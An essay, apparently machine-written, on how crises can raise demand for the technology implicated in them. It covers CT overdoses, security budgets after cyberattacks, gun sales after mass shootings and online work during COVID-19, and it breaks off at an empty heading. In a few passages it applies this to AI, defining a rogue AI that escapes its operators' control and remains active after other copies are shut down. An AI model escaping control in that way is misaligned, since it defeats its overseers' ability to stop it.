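# Crises that raise demand for the technology implicated in them

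## What it means for a crisis to raise demand for the technology behind it

Some disasters strengthen people's reliance on the technology that caused them. A small crisis of this kind involved computed tomography (CT), which combines many X-rays into detailed images of the body. A chest CT scan delivers about 350 times the radiation of a chest X-ray. In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that a Los Angeles medical centre had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans, because staff had reconfigured a scanner wrongly. The *New York Times* ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. Galasso and Luo (2019) found in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* that high-radiation scans of older patients then fell by about 20% relative to other imaging. But the rate at which hospitals and clinics replaced or upgraded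 CT scanners rose by about 25% relative to chest X-ray machines. Patents on radiation safety rose by about 110%, and manufacturers brought about 30% more new radiation devices to the FDA, both relative to comparison groups.

An implicated technology is one that caused a crisis, carried it or served as the means of attack. Protective demand is the purchase or funding of a technology to guard against harm done with that same technology, as when a hospital alarmed by scanner overdoses buys a scanner with a dose alarm. Avoidance is when users give up the technology, or use it less, because of the harm it did. The CT accidents led to both. Whether a crisis counts as raising demand also depends on how broadly the technology is defined. When hospitals replace old scanners with safer ones, demand for the old model can fall while demand for scanners overall rises.

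### Cause, channel or bystander

A technology can cause the harm directly, as a scanner does when a wrong setting delivers too much radiation. It can also be the means of an attack, as computer networks are in cyberattacks and guns are in mass shootings. Cyberattacks raise sales of security software, and mass shootings raise sales of guns. Or it can be a bystander that people turn to in a crisis. Computers did not cause the COVID-19 pandemic, but offices moved to video calls, and Matt Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* describes research by Bloom and colleagues that found a jump in the share of US patent applications about remote work. A bystander technology is not implicated in the crisis, and demand for it is not protective in the sense above, but it belongs in the comparison because sales figures alone cannot distinguish it from the other cases.

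Responses to a crisis should differ depending on whether the technology was involved in an accident, used in an attack or only a bystander. After an accident, switching the machine off removes the danger, so avoiding the technology works. After an attack, avoiding it often removes very little of the danger because the attacker still has the weapon, and the victim may conclude that it is sensible to own a better one. If the technology was only a bystander, avoiding it prevents no harm because it caused none.

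AI can be in any of these positions. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and outside their control, would be a cause. The same system used by a criminal would be a channel, and one that helped hospitals through an epidemic would be a bystander. A rogue AI fits the scheme awkwardly because it would be both the malfunctioning machine and the attacker, so its owner could switch off every other copy and still face the one that had escaped.

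### What can rise, and how to add it up

"Demand" covers at least four quantities. Purchases are the easiest to count. Dependence is harder to see. It grows as organizations retrain staff and get rid of old equipment, which makes going back expensive. By one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to the images from newer low-dose scanners, and they would presumably have to adjust again to go back. Public funding can grow even when private buyers want no more of the technology. The pace of development, which economists often track through patents and new products, can increase without a rise in sales. It can also stay flat during a sales boom if manufacturers already had the products available.

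For any one of these quantities, a simple sum separates the forces at work. Set the level that would have prevailed without the crisis at 100. Then:

Demand after the crisis = 100 + P + S + F − A − R

P is protective purchases. S is switching, where people take up the technology because the crisis made the alternatives unavailable. F is purchases brought forward by buyers who would have bought a year or two later anyway. A is avoidance. R is restriction, where a law, a regulator or a supplier stops people from buying, selling or using the technology. Restriction often does not happen. After the CT overdoses, 134 members of Congress co-sponsored a bill to require certification of scanner operators, but Congress never enacted it.

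Here is an invented example in which P, S, A and R hold steady for three years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective purchases (P) | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Switching (S) | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Brought forward (F) | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Avoidance (A) | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Restriction (R) | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Total demand | 108 | 100 | 104 |

The measured effect depends on which year an analyst examines. Demand is 8% higher in the first year but unchanged in the second, because some buyers who would have bought then had already done so. The lasting gain is 4%, assuming that fear does not fade. If protective purchases halve by the third year, total demand falls to 98% of its level before the crisis.

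When buyers bring purchases forward, the later drop in sales can be large. In 2009 the US government paid drivers to trade old cars for new ones (the "Cash for Clunkers" scheme). Mian and Sufi (2012), in *The effects of fiscal stimulus*, compared cities that had many eligible cars with cities that had few. The scheme sold an extra 370,000 cars in July and August, but over the next ten months the cities with the most eligible cars bought fewer, which cancelled most of the gain. Although this case involved no disaster, a buyer who replaces a scanner two years early out of fear leaves the same gap in later sales.

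The base of 100 needs as much care as the additions to it, because nobody observes what demand would have been without the crisis. US use of CT had been climbing until 2011, and the average number of exams in the following years was about 10% below that peak. Galasso and Luo point out that this figure understates the fall, since use might have kept climbing without the scandal. They therefore compared high-radiation scans with MRI and ultrasound, which use no ionizing radiation. Any claim that a crisis raised demand depends on a comparison like this or on a guess about the trend.

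### The ordinary case: inventions after natural disasters

Natural disasters are a useful benchmark for the effect of a frightening event when no technology is implicated. People cannot respond to an earthquake by giving up a technology that caused it, but they can still demand protection. Miao and Popp (2013), in *Necessity as the Mother of Invention*, provide the standard estimates. In their account, heavy losses raise the risk that people perceive, which raises demand for protection, and firms that expect this demand invest in better products.

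They counted successful patent applications in up to 30 countries between 1984 and 2009 for four technologies: quake-proof building, earthquake detection, flood control and drought-resistant crops. They then related each country's yearly count to its deaths or economic losses from the matching disaster in that year and the five years before. They controlled for fixed differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, income, political institutions, overall patenting and the existing stock of patents in the field. Because a country with good defences loses fewer lives, they also ran a version that used the physical force of the event, such as earthquake magnitude, to isolate the part of the loss that came from nature.

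| Technology | Extra loss | Change in patent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Quake-proof building | 1,000 deaths | +18.6% to +23.8% over about five years |
| Earthquake detection | 1,000 deaths | +1.3% in the same year; no significant effect over five years |
| Flood control | 1,000 deaths | +88% over about five years |
| Flood control | $1 billion | +4.8% to +11% in the same year |
| Drought-resistant crops | $1 billion | about +20% over about five years |

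The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The 88% for floods is a coefficient from a logarithmic model, read directly as a percentage; converted properly, it implies that patenting more than doubles. It also describes a rare event, since the average country in the flood sample lost about 60 people a year. Japan accounts for roughly four-fifths of patents on quake-proof building, so that estimate depends heavily on one country with strict building codes. Miao and Popp suspect that the slow, steady response in building came partly from regulators who tightened codes after each earthquake. The drought effect nearly disappears when disasters are measured by physical force, which they attribute to their drought index being a poor proxy for losses.

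In most of their estimates the effect is gone after about five years. Noy and Strobl (2022), in *Creatively Destructive Hurricanes*, studied a longer period, matching 118 years of US patents to hurricane damage in 3,084 counties. After an average damaging storm, a county's patents that mention hurricanes rose by at most 6.8%, peaking about three years later, and then the effect disappeared. Patents of every kind fell, and seventeen years after the storm they were 5.1% below the level expected without it. A study that tracked only hurricane patents for three years would have found the increase and missed this decline. Noy and Strobl suggest that patenting fell because educated people moved away and firms became more cautious about risk.

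Inventors may respond to more than expected sales. *Inventors' Personal Experience of Natural Disasters and Green Innovation* (Keding and Ritterrath, 2025) found that French and German inventors personally affected by a natural disaster went on to produce 8.2% more green patents, mostly for cutting emissions, while their other patenting did not change. If this holds more widely, a crisis can redirect research before customers ask for the resulting technology.

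### Why striking cases mislead

Crises that raise demand for the technology behind them attract attention because the outcome is perverse. Cases in which people stopped using a technology are duller, so a collection of examples gathered from memory will contain too few of them. A count of how crises affect demand should include the airships and nuclear reactors that people abandoned after accidents, along with the guns and security software whose sales rose after crises.

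Galasso and Luo's work shows how much the choice of case matters. In CT scanning, a safety scare raised innovation. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) finds that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after US suppliers of the polymers used in them suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. Both are medical technologies under the same regulator, yet the two cases support opposite generalizations. Studies of product recalls also conflict. In their review of that literature, Ball and colleagues find that recalls of medical devices hurt the firm concerned and help its rivals' innovation, while Krieger and colleagues find the reverse for drugs.

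A pattern that appears in single cases can disappear in a broader sample. Political scientists have long argued that disasters open the way to reform, mostly from one or a few cases at a time. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compares how 85 governments scored their own disaster policies in 2007–2011 and in 2011–2015. Sixty-three countries reported progress, but those that had suffered more frequent or more severe disasters than their long-run average progressed no faster than the rest, and if anything slightly slower. Because most countries reported progress, a researcher who studies only stricken countries will usually find reform after a disaster and can easily conclude that the disaster caused it. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered deaths well above their historical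 average, yet Chile's score rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale while Japan's hardly moved. The scores are self-reported and cover only eight years, so they cannot rule out slower effects, but they do weaken arguments that rest on a single case such as Chile.

Choosing crises before looking at their outcomes helps avoid a biased sample, but the sample can still be skewed. Miao and Popp included only countries with at least five patents in a field, which left out ten of the fifteen countries that drought strikes most often. Their results therefore describe countries with the laboratories and money to respond.

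### Wider use and greater capability

When AI is the implicated technology, a crisis can raise demand for wider use or for greater capability. Wider use means that more people, firms or agencies use AI of a given ability, as when a thousand companies respond to an AI-assisted break-in by installing an existing AI system to watch their networks. Greater capability means building AI systems more able than the best existing ones (frontier AI), as when a government responds to the break-in by paying a developer to train such a system. The difference matters a great deal because wider use exposes more people to faults that someone may already have found, while greater capability creates systems whose faults nobody has had the chance to find.

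Sales and research affect each other, since subscriptions pay for research and better products attract subscribers, but one can change without the other. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) found that after lawsuits over medical devices, firms introduced fewer new products in the affected categories but did not slow their patenting. An AI developer under public pressure could likewise hold back releases while it continued training stronger systems in private, and sales or user figures would reflect the held-back releases but not the training.

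Faster development need not mean greater capability either. After 2009, much of the new work on CT scanners went into an image reconstruction method that engineers had known since the 1970s but had set aside because it was slow. It could cut the radiation dose by up to 90%, but at first it processed images more slowly and, for some uses, produced poorer ones. Buyers had begun to pay for safer scanners even when they performed worse. Galasso and Luo use a formal model to argue that a scare shifts research towards safer products, but increases total research only when existing products are much less safe than science allows. When products are already close to that limit, the loss of interest in riskier ones outweighs the gain in research on safer ones. By that reasoning, the effect of an AI disaster on development would depend partly on whether developers were able to build safer designs, and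 on whether frightened buyers wanted those designs or a system stronger than the attacker's.

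## Buying protection: security spending after cyberattacks, gun sales after mass shootings

After a cyberattack, a company often buys more software, the technology that let the attacker in. Managers who had thought a break-in unlikely raise their estimate of the risk, and managers at similar companies may do the same when they read the news. A higher estimate justifies a bigger security budget, much of which goes on software. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, noted that companies were already spending more on measures including virus scanners, firewalls, encryption, intrusion detection and automated backup. Most of these are programs that run on the same computers and networks as the company's other software.

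A cyberattack does not always lead a company to spend more on security. Its managers may put the attack down to bad luck, decide that protection costs more than it saves, or avoid the risk by taking the information off the network. Economists have a well-developed theory of how much companies should spend on security, but much less evidence on what they do after a breach.

### How large a budget the risk justifies

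Gordon and Loeb consider a company deciding how much extra to spend on protecting one body of information, such as a customer list. The threat probability t is the chance that someone attempts a break-in. The vulnerability v is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more. The loss λ is the cost of a successful break-in. Gordon and Loeb hold t fixed, reasoning that a company usually has more influence over its own weaknesses than over its attackers, and they write L for tλ. With no new spending, the company expects to lose vL.

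Spending z dollars lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. In one of the two families of cases that Gordon and Loeb work through, that chance becomes

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. With β = 1 and α = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, and it takes another $200,000 to halve it again. The company wants to maximize the loss it avoids minus the money it spends, which is

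[v − S(z, v)]L − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives vβαL/(αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1, and solving for z gives the best budget:

z* = [(vβαL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

Suppose L is $10 million, α and β are the same, and an attack leads managers to raise their estimate of v from 0.1 to 0.4.

| | v = 0.1 | v = 0.4 |
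|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no new spending | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Best budget z* | $216,000 | $532,000 |
| Budget as a share of that expected loss | 22% | 13% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds after spending | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Expected loss that remains | $316,000 | $632,000 |

The company's security budget grows about two and a half times when its estimated vulnerability quadruples. Each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, so the company stops well short of restoring the safety it thought it had. It still expects twice as many breaches as it did before the attack.

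News of an attack on another company affects the best budget through t, the likelihood of an attempted attack. If a break-in at a competitor convinces managers that t is twice as high as they had thought, L doubles to $20 million and, with v still at 0.1, the best budget rises from $216,000 to about $347,000. In the original example, z* is zero whenever v is 1% or less, so a scare that raises a manager's estimate of v from 0.2% to 0.8% should not lead to any spending.

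Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for two families of functions, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. The first is the family above, with any α above zero and any β of at least 1, and the second is S(z, v) = v^(αz+1). When β = 1 in the first family, the ceiling is 25%. The proof assumes that new security measures carry no fixed costs, and Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every function that meets their general assumptions. Theorists who relaxed one of the model's conditions have since found cases in which the best budget reaches 100% of the expected loss, so the 37% ceiling is not a general law.

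In the family v^(αz+1), a worse scare can reduce spending, because very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same α and an L of $400,000, a company that estimates its vulnerability at 0.5 should spend about $47,000, but one that estimates it above roughly 0.7 should spend nothing, since no affordable amount would help much. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its divisions. So many people could leak the secret that guarding it may not be worth the cost.

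### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb's company decides only how much to spend on protection and cannot stop holding the information. They do mention the extreme case of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly safe but unusable. The worked example can be extended to let the company delete the information instead. Keeping it costs the security budget plus the remaining expected loss, which is just over $500,000 at v = 0.1 and about $1.16 million at v = 0.4. A company that earns $2 million from its customer list keeps it in both cases and buys more protection after the attack, while one that earns $800,000 keeps it before the attack but should delete it afterwards. Few companies can do without computers altogether, which helps explain why they respond to cyberattacks by buying protection, but many could hold less data on them.

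Gordon and Loeb's most important omission is that security products can themselves cause harm. They assume that every additional dollar of security spending makes a breach less likely, but attackers can exploit flaws in security software, which often has wide powers over the machines it protects. Security software can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

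Suppose the model also included flaws in security products, which add half a percentage point (an invented figure) to the chance that an attempted breach succeeds for every $100,000 spent. At v = 0.4, the best budget then falls from $532,000 to about $416,000. A company that ignores the added risk and spends $532,000 faces a 9.0% chance that an attempt succeeds, rather than the 6.3% it expected. If it suffers another breach, its managers may well conclude that v was higher than they thought and that they should spend more.

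Some of the other simplifications make the model's best budget too low. In models where the attacker chooses how much effort to make, the best budget can be substantially higher than in Gordon and Loeb's. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company cares only about average losses. They accept that this is unrealistic when a loss could be catastrophic, so they exclude the protection of national assets. A government that fears a disaster would be willing to pay more than the formula allows. The model also covers only a single period, so it can't show how long managers go on believing that v is 0.4.

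### Share prices and budgets after breaches

Investors appear to expect breaches to increase sales of security products. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) is an event study, which compares a company's share return around an announcement with the return predicted from its usual relation to the market. Companies that announced a breach lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days, while companies that develop security technology gained 1.36%. This is some of the most direct evidence in this field of demand for protection, though it measures traders' expectations rather than customers' later purchases.

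The breached companies' losses also matter for the theory, because they are part of λ and a company that loses little has little reason to spend. Later researchers disagree about the size of these losses. Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007), in *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements*, found no significantly negative returns after breaches, overall or when they analysed the kind of breach, the type of company and the period separately. *Do security breaches matter?*, a review of this literature, describes one later study that found significant losses, larger for technology companies, and another that reached no strong conclusion.

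If shareholders and customers barely punish a breach, the best security budget under Gordon and Loeb's formula can be zero even for a very vulnerable company. In the worked example with v at 0.4, it reaches zero once L falls to $250,000. An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations argues that companies do choose to under-invest in security when a breach has mild economic consequences.

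Governments have tried to raise those consequences by forcing companies to disclose breaches. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2002, and the other states followed. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes the theory behind these laws, which is that customers will refuse to buy from a company that has exposed their data, and fear of losing that revenue will push companies to improve their security beforehand. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, the law raises λ, so z* should rise.

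Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, tested the prediction on 213,810 companies. Web servers, the programs that deliver a company's web pages, usually send visitors their name and version, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of the web, had stored this information for years. Murciano-Goroff used these records to track the age of each company's server software month by month. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach, so keeping it current is a form of protection. He compared companies based in California with companies elsewhere, before and after California's breach disclosure law, and used financial companies, which already had to disclose breaches under federal law, as a check.

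The law led Californian companies to run server software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer, or about ten days on average. The thousand most visited websites moved to software about a month newer. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest. It is probably somewhat larger than his comparison suggests, because the law also covered companies in other states that had Californian customers, and any response by those companies narrows the measured gap. His measure also leaves out most security spending. Updating a server usually takes staff time and perhaps some hours offline, but no licence fee, so a company could have bought a great deal of security software without updating its server any sooner.

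Companies responded more clearly where the law rewarded a particular purchase. Murciano-Goroff cites work by Miller and Tucker, who found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with disclosure laws. Many of these laws exempt encrypted data, so a hospital that loses an encrypted file does not have to report the loss. Encryption protects patients and also spares the hospital embarrassment, so the increase in purchases could reflect either motive or both. Other researchers have found that companies subject to disclosure laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weak IT controls. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the laws reduced breaches.

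Fear of breaches can also lead companies to save money. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* reports that US companies held more cash after their states passed disclosure laws. Companies that suffered a breach also held more cash, raised less outside finance and cut investment. The cuts may not have affected security, but they count against the assumption that a breach simply enlarges the security budget. Overall, the evidence that breaches raise companies' security spending is weaker than usually assumed. Investors in security companies expected sales to rise, but the measured changes in companies' own behaviour range from modest increases in protection to cuts in investment, and none of these studies measured security budgets directly.

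### Gun sales after Sandy Hook and San Bernardino

Gun purchases are easier to follow, because American gun dealers must run a background check on each buyer and the federal government publishes monthly counts of these checks. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Levine and McKnight (2017), in *Firearms and accidental deaths*, used the increase in background checks to estimate that Americans bought about three million more guns than they otherwise would have. Sales rose at once and peaked in January 2013, and the surge was over by the end of April.

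Background checks only roughly measure gun sales. A buyer may purchase several guns on one check, many private sales involve no check at all, and some checks are for permits rather than purchases. California keeps better records, because nearly every transfer of a gun in the state must go through a licensed dealer who reports it. In *Handgun Acquisitions in California After Two Mass Shootings*, Studdert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used records of all 2.9 million handguns that Californians acquired between January 2007 and February 2016 to study the weeks around Sandy Hook and the attack of 2 December 2015 in San Bernardino, California, in which a married couple killed 14 people.

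To estimate how many handguns people would have bought anyway, they fitted a statistical model to the sales record up to three months before each shooting, allowing for the trend and for seasonal peaks such as the day after Thanksgiving. The surge is the difference between actual and predicted sales. In *The impact of spikes in handgun acquisitions on firearm-related harms*, Laqueur, Kagawa and colleagues (2019) later applied a similar method to a longer period that began with President Obama's re-election, five weeks before Sandy Hook.

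| Surge | What the researchers counted | Size | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| California after Sandy Hook | Handguns | 53% above expected over six weeks (25,705 guns) | Normal after seven to eight weeks |
| California after San Bernardino | Handguns | 41% above expected over six weeks (27,413 guns) | Normal after seven to eight weeks |
| California after the 2012 election and Sandy Hook combined | Handguns | More than 55% above expected over 11 weeks (36,142 guns) | About six weeks after the shooting |
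| United States after Sandy Hook | Background checks | About 3 million guns | End of April 2013 |

The Californian estimates are uncertain by thousands of guns either way, with a range of about 15,000 to 38,000 for San Bernardino. They also leave out rifles and shotguns, which made up 45% of the state's gun purchases in 2014 and 2015. *After mass shootings, Californians respond by acquiring handguns* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reports that purchases of these guns rose in step with handgun purchases around the time of the San Bernardino shooting.

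The national and Californian studies seem to contradict each other. *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, The Spoke's summary of the national study, lists California among the states with no surge. Much of the conflict probably comes from how each study measures the increase. The 53% rise in California amounts to only about seven extra handguns per 10,000 residents, while three million extra guns nationally is about 95 per 10,000 Americans. A state's sales can rise sharply from their normal level and still look flat beside those of New Hampshire or West Virginia, where the surge was very large.

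These surges made up less than a tenth of a year's handgun purchases in California. The long-run increase was much larger, with average weekly purchases rising from 3,315 in the first year of the records to 9,268 in the last, or about 300,000 more handguns over the year. Studdert and colleagues call for research on whether repeated shocks lead to a lasting rise in ownership. Their own data can't answer this because they followed sales for only twelve weeks after each shooting, too short a time to show whether sales later dipped because people had bought earlier than planned.

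Both shootings were also exceptional. Studdert and colleagues chose them before analysing any data because of their death tolls and intense news coverage. The United States has more than five public mass shootings a year, excluding gang violence, according to *Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations*. The response to the two most publicized attacks may not resemble the response to the others.

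### Fear of attackers and fear of a ban

People who rush to buy a gun after a mass shooting may want to defend themselves, or they may expect the government to restrict sales and want to buy while they can. Those who want protection will keep buying as long as attacks seem likely, whatever politicians do, but those who fear a ban will stop when the threat of one recedes. If no ban follows, part of the surge consisted of purchases people would otherwise have made later.

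Total gun sales don't show whether buyers feared being attacked or feared stricter gun laws, because a mass shooting raises both fears at once. After a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, on 12 June 2016, President Obama repeated his call for stricter gun laws within a week, and background checks set a monthly record in June, according to *The impact of the Orlando mass shooting on fear of victimization*.

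Elections help separate fear of gun control from fear of a shooter, because an election can raise the prospect of new gun laws without an attack. Laqueur and colleagues report findings from Depetris-Chauvin's *Fear of Obama* (2015), a study of gun demand around the 2008 presidential election. Background checks jumped after Obama won in 2008 and again after he won in 2012. Violent crime did not suddenly change on either day, but the prospect of new federal gun laws did. Elections don't isolate fear of gun control perfectly, because some buyers may have feared disorder or had other objections to Obama, but fear of a shooter cannot explain these surges.

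California restricted the sale of certain types of handgun from 1 January 2015, and handgun purchases there surged in the last weeks of 2014. Federal data show no matching peak, and Studdert and colleagues attribute the Californian one to the law. This is an even clearer case of people buying ahead of a restriction, because they knew it was coming and were not reacting to a mass shooting.

The surge after Sandy Hook looks largely like buying ahead of a ban, at least nationally. It lasted about five months, and *Wellesley Faculty Find that a Jump in Gun Sales* (2017), published by the college where Levine and McKnight work, links its timing to the political debate over gun control, which ended in April 2013. The new restrictions that buyers feared never came. In California, sales returned to normal within two months. Buyers there already faced a ten-day wait and a limit of one handgun in any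 30 days, so they may have expected new federal rules to change less for them.

But self-protection also played a part. The clearest sign is that after San Bernardino, handgun purchases rose by 85% in and around the city and by 35% in the rest of California. People in both areas lived under the same state laws and faced the same chance of new ones, so the prospect of a ban cannot easily explain the difference. After Sandy Hook, on the other side of the country, purchases rose about as much in the San Bernardino area as in the rest of California.

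The pattern among first-time buyers also fits this reading. In the six weeks after Sandy Hook, purchases by people with no handgun purchase on record since 1995 were 72% above expected, compared with 35% for repeat buyers. After San Bernardino the figures were 52% and 29%. First-time buyers accounted for more than half of each surge. Someone who already owns a gun gains less safety from another, but might still want one if worried about a ban. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about distance, because first-time buyers could also have been people who had always meant to buy a gun and feared losing the chance.

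Buying ahead of a ban only makes sense if the buyer can keep the product. A gun bought in December still works after a law takes effect in January, and so does an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. A customer who pays to use an AI system on the developer's servers has nothing to store, and the developer can switch off access. If a government proposed restrictions after an AI disaster, people rushing to act before they took effect would therefore mainly download open-weight models and buy hardware to run them.

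### Injuries and deaths after the surges

The sales surges were brief, but guns last for decades, so more of them remained in people's homes. Levine and McKnight compared places and periods with larger and smaller increases in gun sales and estimated that the extra exposure after Sandy Hook caused about 60 additional accidental gun deaths. About 20 of the dead were children, as many as the gunman killed at the school, according to The Washington Post's *Surge In Gun Sales After Sandy Hook* (2017). Business Insider's *After the Sandy Hook shooting, gun sales spiked* reports that the rate of accidental gun deaths rose 27% overall and 64% among children. In a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *Sandy Hook Claimed Many More Lives Than We Realize*, Levine and McKnight suggest that accidents happen before owners put a gun away safely, whether it is new or an old one taken out of storage.

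The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, argued in *The Science of Selling Gun Control* (2017) that Levine and McKnight's result depended on which years they chose to analyse. The lobby has an interest in the answer, but the choice of comparison period does matter when the outcome is a few dozen deaths. Laqueur and colleagues give a different total from the same research, about 137 deaths, which is another reason to treat 60 as approximate.

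Their own study used hospital records from 499 Californian cities. Cities where people bought more extra handguns after the 2012 election and Sandy Hook had higher rates of gun injury over the following year. Each extra handgun per 1,000 residents was associated with a 4.4% higher rate. That implies about 290 additional injuries statewide (plausible range 0 to 616), a rise of nearly 4%. The result lost statistical significance when they measured purchases in one-week periods. They found no change in gun deaths, though their data had little power to detect one. Bicycle, machinery and car injuries did not rise in the cities with larger surges, so a general increase in injuries or hospital visits is unlikely to explain the pattern.

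Depetris-Chauvin found that states with larger increases in gun buying after the 2008 election were 20% more likely to experience a mass shooting afterward. If the extra guns were the reason, fearful buying raised the chance of the kind of event that sets off more such buying. That is hard to establish by comparing states, because mass shootings are rare and the states where people rushed to buy guns in 2008 probably differed in other ways too.

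## Losing the alternatives: digital services during COVID-19

When governments closed shops and offices in the spring of 2020, many people moved their shopping and work online because they had no other way to do either, whereas someone frightened by a mass shooting can still decide not to buy a gun. Digital technology did not cause the pandemic (whether virus research did is a separate dispute), so users had no harm to forgive. The case can show how reliance on a technology grows when a crisis removes the alternatives, and how much of that reliance remains when they return.

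### How a closure turns into reliance

To use the new option, people first spend time and money that they won't have to spend again, for example on buying a laptop, opening accounts and learning the software. In surveys between May 2020 and June 2021, American workers reported spending an average of 15 hours learning to work from home and setting up a space for it. They and their employers also spent an average of $561 on equipment. Suppliers expand to meet the demand, and governments relax rules that had held the new option back. In March 2020, for example, the US health department announced that it would not penalize doctors who saw patients over ordinary video apps in good faith. It went back to enforcing the normal rules in 2023.

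A small calculation shows why some of this can outlast the closure. Let a be the monthly value to a firm of doing things the old way, b the monthly value of the new way, C the one-off cost of switching and n the number of months the firm expects to benefit. In normal times the firm switches only if

n(b − a) > C

Suppose an accounting firm could replace client visits with video meetings for a setup cost of $3,000. The firm plans three years ahead, so it switches only if video is better by more than about $83 a month. If video is better by only $50 a month, the firm stays with visits. A lockdown then makes visits impossible, and the firm pays the $3,000 anyway. When visits resume, it has already paid for setup, so it keeps the video meetings because they are still better by $50 a month. If video were worse than visits by $50 a month, the firm would go back to visits despite having spent the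 $3,000.

The firm may also have been wrong about b. If it had believed video was $50 a month worse when it was really $50 better, the lockdown would have corrected the mistake, and the firm would keep video even if setup had cost nothing. A closure can remove a one-off cost or a mistaken belief that stops people from adopting something useful.

### Online shopping went back to its trend

The broadest evidence on shopping comes from Mastercard's records. *Back to Trend* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022) used them to calculate the online share of card spending in 47 economies from January 2018 to April 2023, and measured how far each economy's share departed from its 2018–2019 trend. In the month when each country's reported infections peaked, usually early 2022, the online share averaged 57% above its 2019 level. By April 2023 it was 16% above its level before the pandemic, but the old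 trend would have produced a rise of about 15%. With economies weighted by spending, about a fifth of the peak departure from trend remained.

The shift online differed widely between kinds of business. Restaurants and bars took 7.3% of their card spending online in 2019 and 32.6% at the peak, but by April 2023 that share had fallen below its pre-pandemic trend. The online shares of pharmacies, clothing shops and appliance shops were still above trend. An earlier version of the study, which Cavallo (2022) summarized, had reported a longer-lasting shift in both retail and restaurants, but with data through April 2023 this no longer held for restaurants.

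Official US figures cover a longer period. The series *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, on the St. Louis Fed's data service FRED, covers retailers but not restaurants or online travel services. The online share rose from 9.1% at the end of 2017 to 11.2% at the end of 2019, an average of 1.05 percentage points a year. The table extends that trend and compares it with the actual share.

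| Quarter | Actual online share | Share on the old trend | Lead over trend (points) | Lead in years of normal growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2020 | 16.3% | 11.7% | +4.6 | 4.4 |
| Q2 2021 | 14.6% | 12.8% | +1.8 | 1.7 |
| Q2 2022 | 14.2% | 13.8% | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Q2 2024 | 16.1% | 15.9% | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 16.9% | 17.8% | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The online share of US retail sales never fell back to its 2019 level. It stayed between 14% and 15% for about two years while the pre-pandemic trend caught up with it, and then began to grow again. How far the share falls short of the trend in 2026 depends on how the trend is calculated. Measured against the slower average growth of the five years before the pandemic, the latest figure in the table is almost exactly on trend. The Census Bureau, which collects the data, has since revised recent quarters upwards by roughly half a percentage point.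 In the revised data on FRED, the share was 17.2% in the third quarter of 2026, before seasonal adjustment, up from 16.5% a year earlier. Online sales are still growing faster than total retail sales, as they were before 2020.

### Remote work stayed

*Why Working from Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021) used surveys of more than 30,000 Americans to forecast that people would work 20% of full workdays from home after the pandemic, up from 5% before it. The share has since stayed above that forecast in their monthly survey, and was about 26% in July 2026 (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *SWAA September 2026 Updates*). Over the previous year, 12% of full-time employees worked entirely from home, 26% split their week between home and the workplace, and 62% worked entirely on site.

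Remote work has nevertheless fallen a long way from its peak, as the share of full paid workdays worked from home shows.

| Education | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 (part-year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 31.4% | 23.9% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| One to three years of college | 39.0% | 30.1% | 25.9% | 23.1% |
| Four-year degree | 54.5% | 40.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| Graduate degree | 59.0% | 43.6% | 36.0% | 32.7% |

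Barrero and colleagues describe these patterns as stabilizing since about 2023, which fits the least educated group better than graduates, whose rate has dropped by three or four points since then. The survey is conducted online and may include too many people who are comfortable with technology, so the true level could be somewhat lower. Neither the drop among graduates nor this possible overestimate is nearly large enough to close the gap with the 5% of 2019. Employers' plans don't suggest a return to that level either, since workers report that their employers intend them to work from home about 1.3 to 1.5 days a week.

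### Executives who expected a leap of years

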